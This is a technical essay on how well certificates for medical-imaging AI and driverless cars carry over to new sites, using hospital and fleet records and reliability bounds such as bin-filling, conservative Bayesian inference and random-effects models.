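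Two types of scan accounted for about half of the scans the tool did not analyse. It analysed 38% of the scans of the heart's arteries and 35% of those of the aortic arch and neck arteries, compared with 84% to 95% of every other type. The hospital's software, which selects images for the model, had not sent the missing scans of these two types. Staff corrected this near the end of the period, after contacting the vendor. The other 585 unanalysed scans were about 13% of all scans of the remaining types, and the researchers could not determine why the tool had skipped them.

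The tool found 21 of the 32 incidental clots on the scans it analysed, a sensitivity of 65.6%. Three more clots were on scans it never received, which lowers the figure to 60%. An assessor who fed the hospital's images straight into the model would have measured 65.6%, but the sensitivity in actual use was 60%. A certificate therefore has to treat the routing software as part of the system under test, even though the vendor doesn't supply it and every hospital configures its own.

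Hospitals also choose when to scan. Radiographers inject a contrast agent that makes blood vessels bright, and the agent passes through the lungs before it reaches the veins of the abdomen. The Dublin hospital waits 35 seconds after the injection when it scans only the chest, and 75 seconds when it scans the chest, abdomen and pelvis together. Clots in the lungs may well be harder to see on the later images.

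| Phase of contrast | Clots found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arterial | 5 of 7 | 71.4% | 36% to 92% |
| Late arterial | 7 of 9 | 77.8% | 45% to 94% |
| Venous | 9 of 16 | 56.2% | 33% to 77% |

The intervals, calculated from the counts by the Wilson method for small samples, overlap almost completely. O'Herlihy and colleagues say their study was too small to compare the phases. Researchers would need about 70 clots in each phase to distinguish reliably between true sensitivities of 56% and 78%. The hospital found nine clots in the late arterial phase in four months, so collecting 70 would take more than two and a half years, and the vendor would probably change the software in that time.

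Results from elsewhere are also hard to compare. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* lists three earlier evaluations of one commercial product for the same task, with sensitivities of 82.5%, 90.7% and 95.5%. It attributes the lowest to clots being rarer in that group of patients. Rarity alone does not change sensitivity, but a hospital with fewer clots may also have smaller ones. The 82.5% comes from only about 40 clots, so its confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 91%. *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm*, a smaller American-style resident review, reports that a commercial tool found 8 of 15 clots on scans ordered for embolism and 1 of 7 on other scans.

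The Dublin figures also omit any clot that both the radiologist and the AI overlooked, because the images were not rechecked for clots missing from the reports. Ten such clots among the analysed scans would lower the tool's sensitivity from 66% to 50%. Ten is plausible, because radiologists had probably been missing many clots before the hospital had the tool. The share of scans with a reported incidental clot rose from 0.35% in 2022 to 0.63% in the same months of 2023, when the tool was in use. O'Herlihy and colleagues also cite a study in which 72% of the incidental clots found in a later search with AI had originally gone unreported.

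### Eye screening in five countries

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a good test of whether one product can work in many places, because programmes photograph the retina in much the same way everywhere. Google's system, ARDA, has results from five countries. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it in service and collects the earlier results. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) adds results from a mobile clinic in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia.

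| Place | Condition to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Disease that needs referral | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| France, 2016 | Disease that needs referral | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Thailand, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| India, first group, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| India, second group, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| Western Australia, 2025 | Moderate or worse | 100% | 94.8% |
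| Thailand, 2022 | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, 45 sites, 2019–2023 | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The American and French rows use the more sensitive of two thresholds. With the other threshold, sensitivity was 90.3% in the United States and 87.0% in France, so the choice of threshold made a bigger difference than the country. The Indian rows from 2019 are for the first of two versions of the model. Specificity was between 92% and 96% in all these tests, varying far less than anything in the haemorrhage records. Three Indian hospital datasets were part of ARDA's training data, so India is not a wholly new site.

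For the Indian evaluation, the researchers drew about 400 photographs at random each quarter from the system's use and had specialists grade them. They kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the difficult ones. Of the 4,537 photographs left, 146 showed severe or proliferative disease, the stages most likely to lead to blindness. ARDA referred all of these patients, though it rated the disease in four of them as less advanced than it was.

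The programme missed none of the 146 cases. From this, Brant and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, estimate that it has referred at least 22,200 such patients since 2019. However, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 2%, so the programme could have failed to refer some 450 patients. With about three cases per site, the study also cannot show whether one of the 45 clinics performs badly.

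Sensitivity and specificity exclude photographs that the system rejects as ungradable. In India, ARDA rejected 20.9% of photographs, and the specialists rejected 13.1%. ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. If rejection depended only on age, ARDA would reject about 24% of photographs at a clinic where half the patients were over 60. In the Pilbara, where the average age was 60, it rejected 4 of 188 photographs, or 2%, so the Indian rejection rates by age do not apply in Australia. Part of the difference may come from the cameras, since the Indian sites used three kinds and the Pilbara clinic used a single automated one.

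The Pilbara clinic ran two other products on the same photographs. RetCAD, from the company Thirona, had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 97.0%. SELENA+, which its developers trained on photographs from Singapore's national screening programme, had a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 80.8%. Its specificity had been 91.6% in its main validation study and 89.0% in Zambia, so it raised false alarms more than twice as often in the Pilbara as in the main study. It also rejected almost 13% of the photographs as ungradable, though ophthalmologists could grade more than half of those.

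All three products were tested on the same patients and photographs, so the Pilbara was a difficult site for SELENA+ in particular. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* makes much the same argument about hospitals as Zhao does about users. It compares the problem with antibiotic resistance, where hospitals keep tables of which drugs work against their own bacteria because another hospital's table may be wrong for them. The Pilbara study is small, with only 39 photographs that showed disease needing referral, but the gap in specificity is based on 135 healthy ones.

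Pooled reviews differ on how much the setting affects accuracy. Eyes On Eyecare (2025), a trade publication, reports a meta-analysis of EyeArt, another screening product, that covers 17 studies and 162,695 examinations. Average sensitivity was 95% and specificity 81%, and the researchers found consistent accuracy across countries' economic settings and types of camera. But the interval for average specificity runs from 74% to 87%, so a health service could expect anywhere from 13 to 26 false alarms per 100 healthy patients. *From validation to public health impact* describes a review of 34 real-world studies of several products, in which the country's income level and the type of camera explained part of the variation in results.

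Rejected images also complicate comparisons between these reviews. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, sensitivity and specificity both fell once the researchers included patients whose photographs were missing or unsuitable for analysis. If clinics leave such patients out, two of them can report the same accuracy even though one sends many more patients home without a result.

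### The same hospitals over several years

Certificates usually outlast the conditions the product was tested in, so it matters whether performance stays stable at a fixed site. Xi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm*, followed an embolism tool from April 2022 to May 2025 at two US hospitals, a university hospital and a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The data include 30,348 dedicated embolism scans, 3,565 of which showed a clot according to the reports.

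Xi and colleagues started with a statistical model that related the tool's success to the hospital, year, scanner, patient and combinations of these, then removed whatever did not improve the model enough. They removed the year when modelling sensitivity but kept it for specificity, which was high throughout. With a little over 1,100 clots a year, the study could detect a change in sensitivity of about four percentage points between two years, so it may have missed smaller changes.

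Both models retained the hospital as a variable but not the scanner. Sensitivity was lower for younger patients, for non-Hispanic Black patients, for men with a low body mass index and for outpatients at the safety-net hospital. The lower sensitivity for these outpatients is a within-class shift, because the effect of being an outpatient depended on the hospital.

Stable performance over three years is reassuring only for the conditions included in the record. Xi and colleagues left out scans from photon-counting CT, a new type of scanner that might have broken the trend. They also used the vendor's language software to help extract the correct answers from the reports. If that software made the same error each year, it would distort the measured level of performance without changing the trend.

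In Grampian, by contrast, monthly figures for each mammography machine showed the jump after the software upgrade, which a yearly average across all machines would have obscured. The changes a hospital can detect therefore depend on how finely it divides its records.

Some changes stop a tool altogether. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Twice, an algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero. In one case, technicians had renamed a type of MRI scan, and the routing rules no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the hospital's technical systems had cut off a tool that outlines the prostate. Staff spotted both from a weekly email and from charts that mark unusual counts.

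Any site could count runs, because counting takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the correct answer for each scan. A similar count by scan type would have exposed the Dublin gap earlier. But a count can't reveal that a model has become less accurate if it still runs on every scan. To watch for that, the Mayo team compares the settings and patients in new scans with those in the development data, and receives an alert when a new scanner model appears. Such an alert shows that the operational profile has changed, but not whether the failure rate has.

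Small before-and-after comparisons are easy to overinterpret. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, the share of unprocessed scans at one site fell from 13 of 59 to 6 of 46 between two periods, and sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9%. Chance is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that the algorithm may have adapted to feedback. The margin of error on the nine-point fall in unprocessed scans is about 14 points, and sensitivity was calculated from even fewer cases.

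### Radiologists who catch the errors

In most of these records, a doctor also reads every image the AI reads. This protects patients but hides the AI's failures from anyone who looks only at outcomes. If the detector misses 18.5% of bleeds and the radiologist finds nearly all of the missed ones, few patients come to harm and the hospital has little reason to investigate. The tool may not make the radiologists more accurate. Willemink describes a University of Alabama study of a haemorrhage detector from the same vendor as Emory's, in which radiologists were right on 99.5% of scans without AI and 99.2% with it.

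In Xi and colleagues' records, radiologists took longest over the scans on which the AI had missed a clot. These scans may simply have been difficult, but the pattern is also consistent with radiologists making up for the AI's misses. A site with less experienced or busier radiologists could therefore have worse patient outcomes with the same AI failure rate, and the AI would look worse there if it were judged by outcomes alone.

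A hospital loses this protection when it lets the AI report images alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses this for X-rays that the software considers normal. Radiologists normally find one another's mistakes by comparing readings, which they cannot do if no radiologist has read the image. Incident reports will not replace that check, since hospitals report few problems with medical devices. The article suggests that radiologists reread a random selection of the images. To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, they would need the usual 3,000 or so rereadings without a miss, and each hospital would need its own 3,000 if the hospitals differ.

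Few sites regularly monitor their AI tools. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, with informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. A hospital may therefore have recorded no failures because its tool works well or because nobody is checking it.

### Crash records of driverless fleets

Operators of driverless taxis can count every mile, and a crash is much harder to overlook than a missed clot. But serious crashes are so rare that one city's record may contain only a handful. In a hypothetical example, a fleet has driven 20 million miles in city A and 5 million in city B, and city B's roads are twice as dangerous for human drivers.

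| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers on the same roads | Fleet's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 million | 4 | 20 | 20% | 5% to 51% |
| B | 5 million | 2 | 10 | 20% | 2% to 72% |

The record supports the claim that the fleet crashes less often than human drivers in both cities, but it provides little evidence about the difference between the cities. Per mile, the fleet crashed twice as often in B as in A. With six crashes in total, though, the true ratio of B's crash rate to A's could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 14.

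The comparison with human drivers depends on the benchmark. If the operator had used a single human rate for both cities, the fleet would have looked worse in B only because B's roads are more dangerous. The benchmark also has to match when and where the fleet drives, since a taxi service that avoids motorways or bad weather has a different profile from the city's drivers. Minor crashes are especially hard to compare, because human drivers do not report all of theirs to the police, while the car's sensors record even light contact. An operator that publishes its own figures also chooses the benchmark.

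Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles for drivers in the United States, so a fleet as safe as those drivers would probably have none in 25 million miles. A record of no deaths over that distance rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 12 per 100 million miles, about ten times the human rate.

Remote staff complicate the record much as radiologists do. If an employee advises a car that is stuck or whose software has low confidence, some software failures never become crashes. The crash rate then reflects both the software and the staff, and it may change when the operator assigns more cars to each employee. The software also changes, so a total of 25 million miles may cover many versions, only the last of which is still on the road. When the operator opens in a third city, it has no miles there and must rely on the record from A and B.

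## What a failure bound is worth when the profile changes

An operator that enters a third city can calculate what its clean record from two other cities is worth there if it knows how the mix of situations differs and assumes that the software's failure rate on each kind of situation is the same in every city. Researchers have several methods for handling a mix that they do not know exactly, but almost all of these methods rely on the same assumption about failure rates.

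### From tests per class to a bound

The simple failure-free bound applies only if the tests follow the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo drop that requirement. Testers run n_i tests in demand class i and N tests in total, and the system passes them all. In use, class i makes up a share p_i of the demands, which may differ from its share of the tests, n_i / N. Nobody knows the failure rate q_i in each class. The bound follows in five steps:

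1. For any given set of failure rates, the chance of a clean record is (1 − q_1)^n_1 × (1 − q_2)^n_2 and so on through all the classes. The testers keep every set of rates for which this chance is at least α and rule out the rest.
2. Each set of rates that they keep gives a pfd in use of Σ p_i · q_i. The bound is the largest of these pfds.
3. No simple formula gives this maximum, so Bishop and Povyakalo replace (1 − q)^n with e^(−nq), which is never smaller. The testers then keep some sets of rates that the exact calculation would rule out, so the bound can only come out too high. Taking logarithms turns the condition into Σ n_i · q_i ≤ ln(1/α).
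4. The right-hand side works like a budget, which is about 3.0 at 95% confidence. Raising the failure rate of class i by a small amount d uses up n_i · d of the budget and adds p_i · d to the pfd. The worst case therefore spends the budget on the class with the highest p_i / n_i until that class fails every time, and then moves on to the class with the next highest ratio. Bishop and Povyakalo call this bin-filling, because each class is like a bin that can hold at most p_i.
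5. A class with at least three tests uses up the whole budget before its failure rate reaches 1 (at 99% confidence, it takes five tests). All the failure probability then goes into one bin, and the bound is

q = max(p_i / n_i) · ln(1/α), with the maximum taken over all classes.

If the tests match the use, p_i / n_i equals 1/N in every class and the formula reduces to the simple bound. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by S, the largest ratio of a class's share of use, p_i, to its share of the tests, n_i / N. If a class is three times as common in use as in the tests, the bound is at least three times as large, at any confidence level. The N tests then give only as strong a bound as N/S tests that match the new profile.

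### A rare class becomes common

In Bishop and Povyakalo's worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, which supports a probability of failure on demand below 0.001 at 95% confidence. Class 3 received only six tests, because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. In use, its share is ten percentage points higher and class 5's is ten points lower.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in use | (p_i / n_i) · ln(1/α) |
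|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

The scale factor is 51, so the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.051, the same bound that about 59 clean tests on the new profile would give. The exact bound is 0.040, because six clean tests rule out a class 3 failure rate above 39%, and class 3 makes up 10.2% of the new profile. The approximation gives a higher bound because e^(−nq) is inaccurate for so few tests and allows a class 3 failure rate of 50%. The system may never fail on class 3, but the six tests can't show that.

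An earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger gives about 0.006 for the same case, which is far too low. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, but the formula doesn't give that figure.) The formula in effect splits the budget between the classes in proportion to their shares in use. The system's faults may not follow that split, and a bound has to allow for all of them being in class 3.

The remedy is to give rare classes a larger share of the tests than their expected share of use. Bishop and Povyakalo compare two ways of doing this when any one class might be ten percentage points more common than expected.

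| Extra tests | Bound if class 3 rises by ten points | Bound for the worst ten-point rise in any class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 300 in class 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| 300 in every class | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

With 300 extra tests in class 3, class 1 becomes the weakest point, whose share could rise from 7.8% to 17.8%. (The paper's table gives 0.0022 for this case, but its text and formula both give a factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 tests in every class increases total testing by 50% and fully restores the original claim.

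Protecting against small errors in the profile takes few extra tests. If a system has 50 very rare classes, running five tests in each adds at most 250 to the 4,600 needed for a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence. But five tests are enough for a class only if it makes up no more than about 0.1% of demands.

### A new site as an untested class

The formula divides by zero if a class has no tests, but the bin-filling argument still works. Raising the failure rate of an untested class uses none of the budget, so in the worst case that rate is 1. The class then adds its whole share p_k to the bound, and the full budget remains for the other classes. If 1% of a hospital's images come from a scanner model that the testers never used, the bound is at least 0.01, no matter how many images from other scanners the system has handled correctly.

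An assessor could treat a whole site as one untested class because nobody knows how the system behaves there. If a new hospital supplies 5% of all the images a product reads, the product's overall failure bound is at least 0.05. At the hospital itself, every demand belongs to the untested class, so the bound is 1 and the earlier tests provide no guarantee there.

To use the earlier tests, the assessor has to assume that the new hospital's images fall into the classes already tested and that the system fails on each class as often as it did before. The new hospital then differs only in how common each class is, which is a mix shift. Statistical analysis can't establish these assumptions, because the data from the tested sites are equally consistent with their being true or false.

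### Reweighting and the worst candidate profile

If the assumption holds, one test campaign can serve many sites. The condition Σ n_i · q_i ≤ ln(1/α) depends on the number of tests and the failure rate in each class but not on the class's share of use, so the tests rule out the same failure rates for every profile. The testers can publish n_i for each class, and each hospital can calculate its own bound from its shares. All of these bounds hold simultaneously at 95% confidence, which would not be true of bounds from separate test campaigns at each hospital.

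This reweighting also works when the tests have produced failures. Suppose the invented detector from the example of sites A and B processes 10,000 images at site A, 9,800 clear and 200 poor. It fails on ten of the clear images and four of the poor ones. For site B, where 20% of images are poor, the reweighted pfd is 0.0048, which happens to equal the true value.

The estimate is much less certain at B than at A. Four failures in 200 poor images are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.6% and 5%. At A, where poor images are rare, the pfd lies between 0.0011 and 0.0020, well below the limit of 0.004. At B it lies between 0.0019 and 0.011, so the assessor can't tell whether the detector meets the limit. Collecting more images at A would narrow these ranges slowly, because only one in fifty would be poor.

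When the maker doesn't know its customers' shares, it can list the profiles it considers possible and certify the worst result. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) describe this approach in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, and warn that it depends crucially on how accurately the list captures the real possibilities. Because the pfd is a weighted average, a site whose mix lies between two listed profiles can't have a higher pfd than both, but a site outside the listed range can. If the maker of the detector assumes that 2% to 20% of images are poor, the worst-case pfd is 0.0048, but a hospital where 30% are poor would have a pfd of 0.0067.

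Bishop and Povyakalo give the number of tests needed when a maker knows only that no class makes up more than a share p_max of the mix. Each class then needs (p_max / target) · ln(1/α) tests without a failure. For a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence, with five classes and a maximum share of one half, that is about 1,500 tests per class, or 7,500 in total. A maker who knows nothing about the mix needs about 3,000 per class, or 15,000 in total. The total grows with the number of classes, and every customer bears the burden of the extra tests needed to cover the most unusual customer.

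### A probability distribution over the mix

Pietrantuono and colleagues prefer to describe the unknown mix with a probability distribution, because assuming the worst case usually requires more testing than using an accurate estimate. They use the Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible list of shares that adds up to 1. It has one parameter per class, and these parameters behave like counts of past demands. If the parameters are 300, 800, 1,500, 1,000 and 400, the expected share of the first class is 300/4,000, or 7.5%. When 100 new demands arrive, assessors add the number in each class to that class's parameter. The shares become more certain as the total of the parameters grows.

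A second distribution describes the failure rate within each class. In one invented example, the system fails on 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 of the 4,000 demands in the five classes, and the expected pfd for the observed mix is 0.0025. It rises to 0.0052 for a mix with 40% of demands in the first class and 10% in the third. The result is a full distribution for the pfd, so an assessor can also find the probability that it exceeds a limit.

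Pietrantuono and colleagues tested the method on five online language services, such as a language detector. They ran 500 tests split equally among the classes, then simulated use with a class mix that differed by about 30%. After 2,500 further requests, the average error in the estimated failure rate fell from 0.024 to 0.005. Part of the gain comes from having more data.

One way to handle further changes in the mix of requests during use is to run several models with longer and shorter memories and choose the one that best explains the latest requests. In experiments, this gave an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a model that kept its whole history. The services tested failed on roughly 2% to 30% of requests, so the experiments are little guide to a system that hardly ever fails.

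The method estimates one site's mix precisely but gives little information about the next site's. If a hospital has recorded 100,000 images and 20% of them were poor, the distribution puts the hospital's true share of poor images between about 19.7% and 20.3%. Another hospital's share could still be 2% or 40%. To describe the differences between hospitals, an assessor would have to fit the distribution to the shares at many hospitals, and the amount of information would then depend on the number of hospitals, not the number of images.

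### Conservative Bayesian inference

The bounds so far use only the test results. A Bayesian assessor also uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes what she believed about the failure rate before the tests, and updates it with the results. When a system never fails in testing, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore require much less of the assessor, who states only beliefs she can defend. For example, experience with similar projects might make her 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Conservative Bayesian inference then uses whichever prior consistent with her beliefs gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

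The calculation is short for a clean record. Suppose that the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineers' goal, and wants to claim that it is at most p, a less demanding figure. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the least favourable rate that the belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the system misses the claim by so little that a clean record hardly counts against it. After n demands without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

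θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For a driverless car, the claim might be at most one fatal accident in 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, and the goal might be a rate 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, the formula requires 75.5 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence in the claim, compared with about 300 million under the simple failure-free bound. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of confidence have different meanings, but the comparison shows how much the required mileage depends on the prior belief. The 90% prior confidence has to come from simulation, checks on the car's safety systems and the record of similar systems.

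### Popov's objection to a single failure rate

Conservative Bayesian inference, in the form above, assumes that the car has one failure rate for all miles. Peter Popov, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, who helped test the Dirichlet method, thinks this assumption makes the inference unsafe to use for cars. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) argues that a company could collect most of its miles on quiet motorways, and a model with a single rate would treat them like miles driven anywhere else. His alternative gives each operating condition its own failure rate and describes the mix of conditions with a Dirichlet distribution.

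He compares the models on an invented case with five operating conditions. Five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The table shows the confidence that the accident rate per mile is below each limit.

| Limit | Before the test | One rate, full prior | One rate, conservative Bayesian inference | Separate rates, uncertain mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
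| 0.002 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| 0.003 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 76.3% |

In the last column, confidence surprisingly fell after 500 miles without an accident. The cars had driven 127 of those miles in the most dangerous condition, and Popov's model uses the test miles to estimate future driving conditions as well as safety, so the expected share of miles in that condition rose from 10% to 23%. The expected accident rate, calculated from his figures, rose from 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile. If the expected mix of conditions had stayed the same, the accident-free miles would have lowered the rate to 0.0020.

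The pessimistic result therefore comes from treating test miles as a sample of future miles. This makes sense for a fleet in ordinary service but not for a test programme, where engineers choose the routes and may seek out difficult conditions. A company that knows its cars will spend 10% of their time in the dangerous condition should keep that figure, and its confidence would then rise.

The figures for conservative Bayesian inference also contain an error. A worst case over many priors can't be more favourable than the result for one of them, yet the worst case is given as 92.6% and the single prior's result as 91.2%. Popov's numbers can be reproduced only by placing the whole 82.1% at an accident rate of 0.001, although his own prior gives just 2.8% to rates that low. Under his stated belief, the method would leave the confidence at 82.1%, and at 41.2% for the limit of 0.002. Both are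 still above the results for separate rates, which supports his conclusion that a method can be conservative about the failure rate and optimistic about a change in the mix.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) develop the theory further in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They stress that a result is conservative only relative to a statistical model, a set of beliefs and a particular claim. They also report that even slight dependence between demands can change the results significantly. This matters for neighbouring miles on one road, which are unlikely to be independent.

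Popov's model treats the failure rates in the five conditions as unrelated, so a million failure-free miles in rain don't raise confidence about fog. He shows that a single-rate model makes the opposite error, because it counts a mile in one condition as a mile in all of them. Real systems lie in between, since one fault may cause failures in several conditions. Popov has no field data to show how strongly the rates are related, because he knows of no public record that breaks down miles and accidents by condition.

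### Carrying a record from city A to city B

Conservative Bayesian inference can also use an assessor's beliefs about how a system's safety compares between two places. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines how far a failure-free record in environment A supports a safety claim in environment B, given a stated level of confidence that the system is no less safe in B. This approach is more lenient than IEC 61508, which accepts past experience only for an identical system under identical conditions of use.

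Sometimes the confidence has a solid basis, for example when engineers have deliberately tested with more of the difficult kinds of demand than the system will meet in use. If the demands within each kind are the same in both places, the pfd must be lower in use, because it is an average weighted by how often each kind occurs. More often the basis is a judgement that B resembles A or is easier.

In Salako and colleagues' driving example, a company has tested a car in City A without a fatality and wants to start a service in City B. It has the same goal and target as in the calculation above, and 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal in each city. The table shows the results of their formulas for three levels of confidence that B is no worse than A. Without any record from A, the company would need 75.5 million fatality-free miles in City B.

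| Fatality-free miles in A | Miles needed in B, 80% confident | Miles needed in B, 95% confident | Miles needed in B, 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 million | 81 million | 77 million |
| 100 million | 88 million | 44 million | 0 |
| 460 million | 92 million | 17 million | 0 |
| 1 billion | 97 million | 21 million | 0 |
| 10 billion | 188 million | 112 million | 0 |

At 80% confidence, the record from A never reduces the driving needed in B. At 95% it can cut that driving by more than three quarters, and at 99% it can replace it completely.

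This is because the company sees a 10% chance that the car misses its goal in B. At 80% confidence that B is no worse than A, the company allows a 20% chance that B is worse. In the worst case, the entire 10% then comes from situations in which the car is excellent in A and inadequate in B, and no number of clean miles in A is evidence against those. At 95% confidence, the chance that B is worse is 5%, so such situations can account for only half of the 10%. In the other half, the car must be inadequate in both cities, which becomes less likely as clean miles accumulate in A.

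The top and bottom rows of the table look absurd because clean miles in A raise the requirement. Over 10 billion miles, even a car that met the ambitious goal would be expected to have about one fatality, so a clean record of that length suggests that the car is almost perfect in A. The worst case is then a car that is almost perfect in A but just misses the target in B. (At 99% confidence the same thing happens beyond about 15 billion miles.) A single clean mile in A raises the requirement for a similar reason. One worst case includes the possibility that the car always crashes in A but is good in B, and the clean mile rules out that whole combination, including the good performance in B.

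Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such beliefs. When a worst case seems unreasonable, they suggest looking for further evidence and stating it, for example that a car that does very well in A is no more likely to do badly in B. They tried a partial version of that belief, which delayed the effect of a very long record but did not remove it.

The approach requires a justified level of confidence that B is no worse than A, and the evidence from hospitals and cities does not support a high level by default. If A and B are two sites chosen at random, each is equally likely to be the worse one, so the confidence should be about 50%. If A supplied the training data, it should be lower still. In the review by Yu and colleagues, only 16 of 86 imaging algorithms did at least as well on outside data as on their developers' own test images. A company that claims 95% therefore needs specific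 reasons to think that City B is easier than City A, which can't be checked with the calculation.

### Whether failure rates inside a class stay fixed

Pietrantuono and colleagues, like the other methods, assume that every change of profile is a mix shift. They state this openly and call such assumptions convenient and possibly incorrect. The results from hospitals and cities allow a rough test of the assumption.

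| Demand class | Change | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with oedema (DenseNet-121) | NIH to Stanford | 57.6% missed | 99.2% missed | 1.7 |
| Hand and wrist fractures (RBfracture) | Best to worst of three hospitals | 6% missed | 25% missed | about 4 |
| Mammograms from one machine model (Mia) | Old to new machine software | 8% to 13% recalled | 24% to 39% recalled | about 3 |
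| Recorded driving scenes (DrivoR) | Familiar to unfamiliar streets | 2.7% scored zero | 5.5% scored zero | 2.0 |

Not all of these rates are strictly failure rates, though nearly all the women Mia recalled at these rates were healthy. Differences in labels and cases may also explain part of the first two ratios, but a reweighted estimate would still have been wrong by a factor of about two to four in each case. The VAIB study of mammography supports the same conclusion.

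Sometimes the assumption holds. MSIntuit, the screening tool for bowel cancer slides, gave almost the same scores on two scanners, and a tumour-outlining model performed almost equally well on five. Each test compared scans from a single group of patients, so the results are good evidence about scanners but not about changes in patients or slide preparation.

The bin-filling argument still gives a bound if failure rates within classes shift by a limited amount. Suppose the failure rate of class i at a new site is at most r_i times its rate at the tested sites. The worst case then maximises Σ p_i · r_i · q_i under the same budget, and the bound becomes max(r_i · p_i / n_i) · ln(1/α). A factor of 4 in every class quadruples the bound, or requires four times as many tests for the same claim, which is a lot of extra testing but possible. However, the factors r_i have to be measured at several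 sites, and the four ratios above are a small and selective collection.

Hospitals could instead define finer classes, one for each scanner model and software version, much like the separate classes for streets that a training drive has or has not covered. The British survey of mammography machines implies between 14 and 49 such combinations. A clinic with one machine meets only one of them, so each combination needs its own 3,000 or so failure-free tests for a pfd of 0.001, or between 42,000 and 147,000 tests in total. The next software update would then add a class with no tests.

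For some changes, no finite factor is large enough. The driving model PlanT 2.0, for example, failed at simulated roadworks once the cones were removed. An assessor who tested it only in a city that uses cones would record no failures in the class "roadworks", but the model could fail every time in that class in a city that marks roadworks with signs alone.

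## Treating sites as a sample

A bound that allows for within-class shift needs an estimate of how much failure rates differ between sites, which requires testing at several sites. A certifier could go further and treat the sites themselves as a random sample, replacing the single operational profile with a distribution over site profiles. Each site's profile is then drawn from that distribution, and each input is drawn from its site's profile.

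A conventional certificate claims that the pfd is below 0.001. A certificate based on a sample of sites would claim, for example, that at least 90% of sites have a pfd below 0.001. Assessors would not need to separate mix shift from within-class shift, because each site's result includes both. But the tested sites would have to be a fair sample of the places where the product will be used.

### The random-effects model

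The standard way to describe such data is a random-effects model. For a detector tested at several hospitals, it has two layers:

- The true sensitivity at hospital i is θ_i = μ + u_i, where μ is the mean over all hospitals and u_i is that hospital's own deviation, with variance τ².
- The measured sensitivity is y_i = θ_i + e_i, where e_i is sampling error, which shrinks as the hospital tests more patients.

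The between-site variance is τ². Researchers estimate it, roughly, by subtracting the variance that sampling error would produce from the variance of the measured results. Most also assume that the deviations follow a normal distribution.

Suppose ten hospitals test the detector on so many patients that sampling error hardly matters. Their mean sensitivity is 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between hospitals. The standard error of the mean is 3/√10, or 0.95 points. For ten observations, the t-distribution gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, or about 88% to 92%.

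An eleventh hospital would have its own deviation from the mean, and the mean itself is uncertain, so the standard error of a prediction for that hospital is 3 × √(1 + 1/10), or 3.15 points. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 83% to 97%. The eleventh hospital has about a 7% chance of falling below 85%, even though 85% is well outside the confidence interval. The confidence interval is useful to a regulator who wants to know the average, but a hospital about to buy the detector needs the prediction interval.

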